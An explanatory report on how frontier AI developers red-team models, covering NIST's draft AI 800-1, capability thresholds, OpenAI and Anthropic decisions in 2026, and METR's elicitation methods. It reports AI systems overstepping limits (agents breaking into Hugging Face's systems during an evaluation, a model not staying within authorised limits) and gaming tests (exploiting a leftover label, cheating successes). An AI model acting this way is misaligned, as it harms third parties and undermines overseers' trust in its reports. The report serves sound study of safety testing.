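# Red teaming guidelines for frontier AI developers: what a credible programme includes and who should run it

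## What red teaming a frontier model means, and how NIST came to write guidelines for it

Red teaming a frontier AI model means searching it for dangerous capabilities, flaws and ways past its safeguards, to inform decisions about training, release or security. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. It reached AI through computer security, where red teams break into an organisation's systems at its request. An AI red team might spend a month trying to get a chatbot to give laboratory instructions for a pathogen, or give a model a test network to attack and see how far it gets.

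Red teaming got an official definition in US policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse. Dedicated teams would usually do the testing with adversarial methods, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. The glossary of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) uses the same wording. The definition is broad enough to cover both a check for sexist job adverts and a six-week attempt to extract a nerve-agent recipe.

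### Red teaming, evaluation, benchmark and audit

Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI systems for deception, wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in early 2024 that the field had few authoritative definitions, and offered its own. It defined an evaluation as the systematic measurement of a property of an AI system. The property may be a capability (what the system can do), a propensity (how likely it is to do it across different settings) or alignment (how far it tends to act as people intend).

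Apollo Research treats red teaming and benchmarking as distinct kinds of evaluation. A red team looks for a specific capability and tries to show that it exists. If a tester finds, after 4,000 attempts, one phrasing that gets a model to write a working recipe for a toxin, the tester has shown that the model can produce the recipe, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A benchmark estimates how likely a system is to behave in a given way over a certain range of inputs. It is usually a fixed set of tasks, the same for every model, and the score holds only for inputs like those in the set.

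Red-teaming results are harder to interpret when the team finds nothing. Apollo Research points out that the model may lack the capability, or the experiment may have failed to bring it out, and current methods often cannot determine which. The value of a null result therefore depends on how good the search was. Benchmarks are also limited, because developers can tune a model to pass them and models can soon score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Apollo Research recommends using both red teaming and benchmarks.

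Auditing is the broadest of these terms, covering evaluations as well as checks on governance and compliance. An auditor might only check whether the developer's staff followed the company's safety policy, without testing the model.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The order asked for red teaming guidelines "especially" for dual-use foundation models, so the definition of that term largely settles whom the guidelines are for. It has several parts, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute carried over into AI 800-1:

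- The model learns from "broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its own training material, without people labelling each example.
- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts. This floor leaves out many smaller, specialised models, although the institute concedes that people can misuse those too.
- It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
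- It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at certain dangerous tasks. A model that fails at such a task on the day of release may still qualify, if a little further training would let it succeed.
- The tasks are ones that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It might also evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

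A model meets the glossary's definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards that try to block the dangerous uses. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model falls outside the guidelines because it refuses to help. The parameter count is the weakest part of the definition, because it is uncertain how size, data and computing power relate to what a model can do, a difficulty the institute itself lists.

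### Why a loose word is a problem

Under the order's definition, a developer can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a new model whether it hired a dozen contractors for an afternoon to provoke offensive replies or gave virologists six weeks with a version of the model that does not refuse. A regulator who reads only the announcement cannot tell which kind of programme the developer ran.

Specialists do not agree on the scope either. Apollo Research uses "red teaming" to mean a search for capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adopted the broad definition in its glossary, but the body of AI 800-1 puts capability testing under evaluation (Practice 4.1) and uses red teaming mainly for attacks on safeguards (Practice 4.2). A developer that red-teams only in that narrower sense learns whether the model's refusals hold, but not how much harm the model could do once someone gets past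 them.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a well-known criticism of this looseness, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and recent industry exercises. They found that the exercises differed in almost everything: their purpose (often vague), what was tested, the people, resources and methods involved, and what anyone did with the results. They objected only to offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk, which they said verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They wrote this before NIST published any draft of AI 800-1.

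The reply to this criticism is that a guideline can define what the critics found unsettled. Apollo Research asked NIST for standard definitions and minimum reporting requirements, modelled on the EQUATOR network's reporting guidelines for health research. AI 800-1 goes some way towards this. For each exercise, the institute suggests that a developer record the risks it was meant to address, the red team's goal, its members and their expertise, and how much time, money and access they had. It also suggests including a summary of the results and the red team's own interpretation of them. Such a record would make it easy to recognise a cursory exercise, such as an afternoon with a dozen contractors.

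But the guideline is voluntary, and the institute offers the documentation for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing", so a developer could fill in every field and keep the file to itself. How well the guideline answers Feffer and colleagues therefore depends on how much developers disclose.

### The request for information

NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, and most of what it publishes for industry is voluntary. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish red teaming guidelines, except for AI inside national security systems, and the work went to NIST. NIST (2023) published a request for information on 21 December 2023 and gave the public six weeks to reply.

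The notice listed twelve topics on red teaming. NIST asked in what order to run an exercise and how to document it, what mix of skills a team needs, how to let outsiders test a system without exposing trade secrets, and whether small firms could afford red teaming. It also asked whether the unit of analysis should be a model, a system or a deployment. Apollo Research answered that testers should examine the whole AI system, with every tool and resource that people could realistically give it, because adding web search or more users can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

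Another answer came from three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Their *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) has only a short passage on red teaming itself. Most of what they wanted from red teaming appears in their broader advice on managing risk. That advice covers four kinds of work, though the grouping is not theirs.

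Schuett and colleagues put deep probing first. They wanted developers to red-team a model at several points in its life, not just once before launch, and to focus on dangerous capabilities, which they thought red teaming was better suited to find than benchmarking. Testers would need enough access to the model for each test.

They also asked for repeatable tests that software can run and score, and said developers should build benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and help others do the same. Schuett and colleagues admitted that nobody yet had a clear way to infer real-world risk from an evaluation result, but they still wanted developers to specify in advance which results would be unacceptable without further safeguards.

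Red teams should include experts from inside and outside the company who know the field under test, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. Experts could also help estimate risk numerically, for example through the Delphi method, in which specialists give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the others' answers. As an example of how a developer might use such an estimate, Schuett and colleagues described a promise to deploy a model only if doing so raised the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. They pointed to nuclear power, where operators follow a long list of concrete rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year. They conceded that such estimates are hard to make for AI and that the methods are immature.

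The fourth kind of work is the secure handling of access and findings. The submission called for research into how to give outside testers enough access securely, and called on developers to share their methods and results "unless this would be harmful". Schuett and colleagues did not say who should judge the harm or who should hold unpublished results. Apollo Research was a little more specific, suggesting that evaluators consult a government agency before publishing anything that could be misused.

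### The two drafts of AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST in 2023, published the first draft of the guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute drew on comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft added material for developers of open models and for other firms in the supply chain. It also put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

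AI 800-1 covers more than red teaming. It explains how to manage the risk of deliberate misuse from before training until after release, and leaves out accidents. The second draft has seven objectives, each with suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents that would show the work was done.

| Objective | What the institute suggests a developer do |
|---|---|
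| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast capabilities from similar deployed models; write down who could cause which harm, and by what steps |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected capabilities to safeguards; plan what to do if those prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Guard the model's weights against thieves and insiders |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Evaluate capabilities; red-team the safeguards |
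| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Install safeguards in proportion to the risk; change or delay the release if too much risk remains |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse; protect and reward people who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose practices | Publish transparency reports; report incidents of misuse |

Most of the red teaming guidance is under Objective 4, but some appears elsewhere. The institute suggests using red teams to test the security around the weights, red teaming again after a developer adds safeguards, and periodically attacking the systems that detect misuse.

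The guideline ends with five appendices. Appendix A is a glossary, and Appendix B lists possible safeguards. The institute added the other three in the second draft. Appendix C sorts tests by their setting (from written questions to a physical laboratory), by how they are graded, and by how closely they resemble real misuse. Appendix D applies the guideline to chemical and biological misuse. There, the institute notes that a developer can judge what its model can do, while government agencies know more about who might use the model in an attack. Appendix E applies the guideline to cyber misuse.

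The second draft does not go as far on numbers as Schuett and colleagues had wanted. The institute recommends estimating likelihood and impact, in figures where possible, and leaving a margin of safety for what the tests may have missed, but it sets no threshold. Each organisation judges its model against its own risk tolerance, so two developers with the same results could both follow the guideline and reach opposite decisions about release.

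### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. He regarded the Biden administration's AI rules as a threat to American competitiveness against China, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). NIST still took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, as planned. The institute had based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024, as well as on the order.

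A search found no final version, though one may exist. In March 2026, NIST's announcement still presented the text as a draft. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the independent policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, listed nothing after the close of comments as of December 2025. NIST has published a later document in the same series, AI 800-4.

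The institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties still include writing guidelines, along with testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST asks it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include evasion of human control, the third example in the 2023 definition.

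The newest name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" and "AI". SI covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a system far more capable than any human. Agencies need not revise older documents, so AI 800-1 can keep its wording, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that legal definitions stay the same for now.

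## Deciding what to test for, when to test, and what result would change a decision

AI 800-1 sets no threshold, so a developer that follows it has to decide for itself what to look for and which results would make it delay a release, add safeguards or stop training. Most of this work is planning, done before anyone tests a model. A developer that skips it may get a score without knowing how to act on it.

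### From a list of harms to a testable question

Planning starts with a list of harms. The list could run to hundreds of entries, so a developer needs a rule for cutting it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, has five criteria for deciding which risks to track most closely:

- There is a plausible causal route from the model to the harm.
- The company can measure the capability involved.
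- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The damage is immediate, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI tracks three areas under this rule: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The measurement criterion is questionable, because being hard to measure doesn't make a harm less likely. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. Any developer with a similar rule needs such a list, or its programme will end up leaving out the risks that are hardest to test.

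For each harm that remains, the developer writes a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what they lack today. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this a threat profile and suggests writing it before training begins. One capability can need several threat models. For example, a criminal gang and a government might both want a model that finds software flaws automatically, but they would use it differently.

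The most useful part of a threat model is the step at which the actor currently fails. Mass harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and an AI model may help with only some of them. If the actor can already do a task with a search engine, a model's high score on that task is weak evidence of added risk. If the actor is stuck because they can't get a controlled material, better advice from a model may not help them. The developer should test the steps where the actor is stuck and a model could plausibly help.

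That step then has to become a question that a test can answer, such as "Can the model correct mistakes in laboratory procedures as well as most specialists can?" This is better than "Is the model dangerous in biology?", which is too vague, because it specifies a task and a comparison, and specialists can take the same test.

### Setting the threshold and the margin

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to a specified response. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also promises to halt further development of Critical models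 until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

These definitions are too general to score a test against. OpenAI therefore chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on particular tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. Crossing a threshold is not conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

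The developer should write down both the threshold and the response before it sees any results. Afterwards, it has a launch date to protect and can easily find reasons to discount a bad score.

A threshold could also refer to risk directly. In early 2024, researchers at GovAI gave the example of a 0.1% limit on the added chance of a biological attack. Later that year, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), also at GovAI, commented on the first draft of AI 800-1 and advised NIST against making release depend on comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They wanted the guideline to cover capability thresholds too, and to recommend checking how close a model is to crossing one. A capability is easier to test than a risk, which also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and how good the defences are. But someone still has to judge how much harm a given capability would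 lead to.

The last planning step is to set a margin for error. Tests can understate what a model can do, because an attacker may have more time than the testers or because the model refuses to answer. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that, when interpreting results, developers allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did.

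Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of tasks, and knows from earlier models that better tools and more attempts add about 10 percentage points. The developer should then respond when a model scores 40%. If it expects the model to improve before the next round of tests, it should respond at an even lower score.

### A worked example: the novice in the laboratory

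OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers all of these steps for one biological threat.

This threat model concerns a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological threat. Astra would reach High if it gave such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI hypothesises that novices mainly get stuck on laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. It therefore used four tests to check whether Astra could answer troubleshooting questions as well as experts, and based the pass marks on experts' own results.

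| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% (roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
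| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column includes the margin. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse some requests of this kind, so it counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised Astra's score on the tacit knowledge test from 17 points below the pass mark to 10 points above it. With the margin, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

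The pass marks are debatable. The 80th percentile of experts is a demanding standard for a threat model about novices, since a novice could gain a lot from a model only as good as an average specialist. A developer that instead used the average virologist's score on the first test, 22.1%, as its pass mark would respond sooner. But a model that answers questions well may still not enable a novice to complete the work, and finding out whether it does requires experiments with people. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests may have become too easy for recent models and is considering dropping them.

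### When to test

The easiest warning to get is a forecast of the model's risks before training. A forecast causes almost no delay and can prevent a developer from building a model that it cannot yet keep secure, though it can be wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests looking at weaker models as well as similar ones, because any risk a weaker model already poses should be a priority when testing the new one. If the forecast is uncertain, the institute suggests testing more often during development and planning extra safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, when its models were approaching High capability in biology and it set out the safeguards it would strengthen, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

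During training, developers can test checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model. This can stop them from scaling up a model they cannot contain or leaving a dangerous one poorly guarded. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that after a few days of evaluations it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Without waiting for a firm result, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

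Acting at this stage can delay training and require a lot of computing power. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after that incident and the early findings on Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

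A developer's own staff often use a new model well before the public does, and they may give it access to code and internal systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI then restricted it for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Testing before internal use can prevent damage by the model and misuse by employees, but it makes researchers wait longer for a tool that would speed up their work. By November, OpenAI required a safety review when a model moved from research to internal use and another when it moved from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

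Tests before release are the last chance to keep a dangerous capability from the public. The model is close to its final form by then, so the results apply most directly to what people will use. But these tests come too late to prevent a theft during training or an accident inside the company. Customers are also waiting by then, so delaying the release after a bad result costs more, and the developer is more tempted to explain the result away.

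Testing has to continue after release, because new tools or further training can change what a model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a change, such as letting customers train the model further, publishing its weights or adding major features, means the old assessment no longer fits. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by 29 September had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Retesting delays the new feature, but the existing model can stay in use. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also restrict access when a test goes badly. It cannot recall published weights, so for an open model it must test the effects of further training before release.

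### Three decisions in 2026

**GPT-6 Astra.** A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) of all severity levels in many real-world critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra protection against attack. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

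OpenAI's experts gave Astra two hardened targets, a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

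Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, found a large improvement too. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold was too imprecise to decide this case because OpenAI did not define how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened". Someone who wanted to keep Astra at High could have cited Irregular's results and argued that two targets are not many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical.

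The finding changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra. The company delayed parts of the work, tightened security and monitoring, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, and did so two days after the announcement.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it has published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. A search found no newer version, though one may exist. Outsiders therefore have no published Critical standard to compare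 Astra's safeguards with.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI held back Astra's planned successor because, it said, it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This was a failure of alignment, so the capability thresholds did not decide it. OpenAI says it sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, and it counts a model's tendency to follow instructions as a possible safeguard. The result clearly stopped a release, but OpenAI's public account of the decision gives no score or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or what it would have to achieve before OpenAI released it.

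In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Yet it wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, for instance if the model helps skilled groups a great deal with known weapons and much less with new ones. But nobody could predict the judgment from the quoted words, because "significantly" doesn't specify how much help the model gives. A developer using such a threshold should state in advance how much help, to whom and with what, would cross it.

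OpenAI tried to quantify a similar threshold for Astra. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company ran four tests of biological design and prediction, each with a pass mark, and Astra scored below the mark on all four. On one test, predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600.

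Numbers like these let anyone check whether Astra passed, but it is less certain that they mark the point where the danger begins. OpenAI admitted that a threshold was difficult to set for three of the tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It uses one of the tests, on viruses that infect only bacteria, as a stand-in for more dangerous work.

### Developers can change their own thresholds

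An obvious objection is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, as it would in a close race, and Anthropic is no longer bound to pause in that situation.

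OpenAI had loosened its own rules in April 2025. Under the new framework, if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk" and that the new version opened the way to releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new framework was not much of a commitment. It also argued that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, which the events of August 2026 bear out.

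Developers want to revise their rules for two main reasons. One is that tests go out of date or turn out to be faulty. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test after it noticed that some versions of its model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Keeping that test for consistency would have made the programme worse.

The other reason is competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it puts itself at a disadvantage and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but it applies to almost any safeguard that puts a developer at a disadvantage, so a developer that accepts it without limits has no firm threshold left. Correcting a faulty test is much easier to defend than weakening the response to a result because a rival is close behind. A developer can show which it is doing by publishing the old and new rules together,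 with reasons for the change, and by judging any model already under test by the old rules.

A company that drops a pledge may still slow down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Both companies made these decisions voluntarily.

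OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, so careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

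Altman and Brockman suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

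## Probing a model's dangerous capabilities in depth

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to find out whether the model has crossed it. A high score is usually enough to show that it has, because the model has done the task, but a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out the capability.

Suppose a developer asks a new model to break into a test server and the model scores zero. It may have refused, or it may have had no command line (the text window for typing instructions to a computer) with which to run an attack. The test software may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have been halfway in when its budget ran out. A determined attacker could get round all of these obstacles, some of them in an afternoon. But a model with no knowledge of hacking would also score zero, so a developer that looks only at the score may release a capable model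 without the safeguards it needs.

Specialists call removing such obstacles capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance on a task through tools, prompting, further training and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what it could do if someone put serious effort into drawing it out. In deep capability probing, skilled testers spend a long time on one dangerous capability to narrow that gap and estimate what remains of it.

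The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cites research in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power. A carelessly tested model may therefore appear only as capable as one trained with a small fraction of the computing power.

METR, a research nonprofit, evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks. It published detailed guidelines on elicitation in March 2024, and that September it suggested that the U.S. AI Safety Institute expand the discussion of elicitation in the first draft of AI 800-1. METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects what people could get out of a model with a plausible amount of extra work. It gives three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. Thieves, employees or, if the model is open, its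 users could modify it. If the developer releases it widely, many users will try different ways to get more out of it. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tests while keeping most of its dangerous abilities.

### From the first run to the final score

The tester should start with a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. METR treats refusals as removable because a small amount of fine-tuning (further training) would probably eliminate them. An easier option for a question-based test is to count every refusal as a correct answer, as OpenAI did for Astra. This is much less useful for a long task, because if the model refuses at the third step of an attack, the tester learns nothing about how it would have handled the rest.

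When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. The Effective Altruism Forum guide *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers offer outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model without the safeguards that normally run during use. Removing refusals may change a model in other ways, so a tester with several versions should follow METR's advice to run them all and use the best, or explain why fewer are enough.

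Next, the tester gives the model tools and scaffolding, the software that passes instructions to the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. METR's minimum is space to reason step by step, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to process at once. METR expects developers to do better, for example by adding a good web browser. For the first draft of AI 800-1, the think tank IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* similarly recommends considering a model's "available affordances", meaning the tools and opportunities it has to act.

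The tester should also check that the model itself is running properly. Compression or a misconfigured server can make it perform worse without producing an error message. The simplest check is to run a few tasks and compare the results with published scores.

The tester then improves the prompts and scaffolding by trial and error. The tester has to do this on different tasks from those that produce the final score, because the resulting set-up may suit only the tasks it was tuned on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes using the same tasks for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, suggests using two to five tasks to get to know the model, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining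 20–30% only for the final score.

With 100 tasks, that might mean 4 for exploration, 70 for tuning and 26 for the final test. The network offers these percentages only as a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks matters more than the proportion. With 26 final tasks, each success changes the score by almost four percentage points.

A set-up can also be tuned too closely to the development tasks. METR suspects this when the model does much better on those tasks than on the final ones. Such tuning may even lower the final score, so METR suggests trying a less specialised version as well.

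Testers also set a budget, usually measured in tokens, the chunks of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. In an example protocol for a whole evaluation, METR (2024) says the computing power for a task should cost at least twice as much as paying a person to do it. If a specialist would need ten hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $2,000 worth of computing power.

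Testing at a minimum token budget doesn't show whether a larger budget would raise the score, so the tester runs the same tasks at increasing budgets, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. If the scores are 20%, 35% and 36%, they have levelled off. If they are 20%, 35% and 50%, they are still rising, so 50% is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example of a token cap lowering a model's measured performance. The institute normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its narrow cyber tasks to compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the cap.

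#### Sorting the failures

Scores alone do not explain why a model failed, so someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what it did. METR divides failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What METR advises |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works for almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
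| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it in the final test too, or work on it with the development tasks and accept what remains |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the development tasks, then count whatever remains as failure |

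It can be hard to tell whether a failure is spurious or reflects a real limit on the model's capabilities. If a model submits an answer unchecked with most of its budget left, METR counts the failure as spurious, since a reminder in the scaffolding would probably fix it. A failure is also more likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, or if the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

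If a failure in the final test is spurious, the tester can fix the cause and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. These corrections can determine whether a model reaches the developer's threshold. For example, a model might solve 8 of 26 tasks (31%) when the threshold is 40%. If the transcripts show that five of the failures were spurious, and the model solves three of those five tasks after repairs, its score rises to 11 of 26 (42%).

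Testers who choose which tasks to rerun can also bias the score in a convenient direction. METR therefore says that testers should never use this discretion to lower the total, and it treats a significant fall after reruns as evidence of gaming. The rule is stricter for successes that look undeserved. Testers may change and rerun those tasks only if there is a clear bug, or if people repeating the task find it much easier than the first group did. METR also wants a written explanation for every run that counts as a failure, which lets an outside reviewer check how the runs were sorted. Some apparent successes come from cheating, and how METR treated these greatly affected its result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

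#### Allowing for later improvements

The last step is to estimate how much capability someone could add to the model after the test, which depends on who they are. UK AISI considers an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A novice with a chatbot subscription may never build an agent with special tools, while a government can hire people to build one. A developer whose threat models include both needs two estimates from the same tests.

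The estimate also depends on the decision it informs. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to allow for further training by outsiders, and before scaling a model up, for the extra capability that more training brings. METR has outlined research that could quantify this safety margin. The developer can check its margin afterwards by comparing the projected score with what people achieved, which should improve the next estimate.

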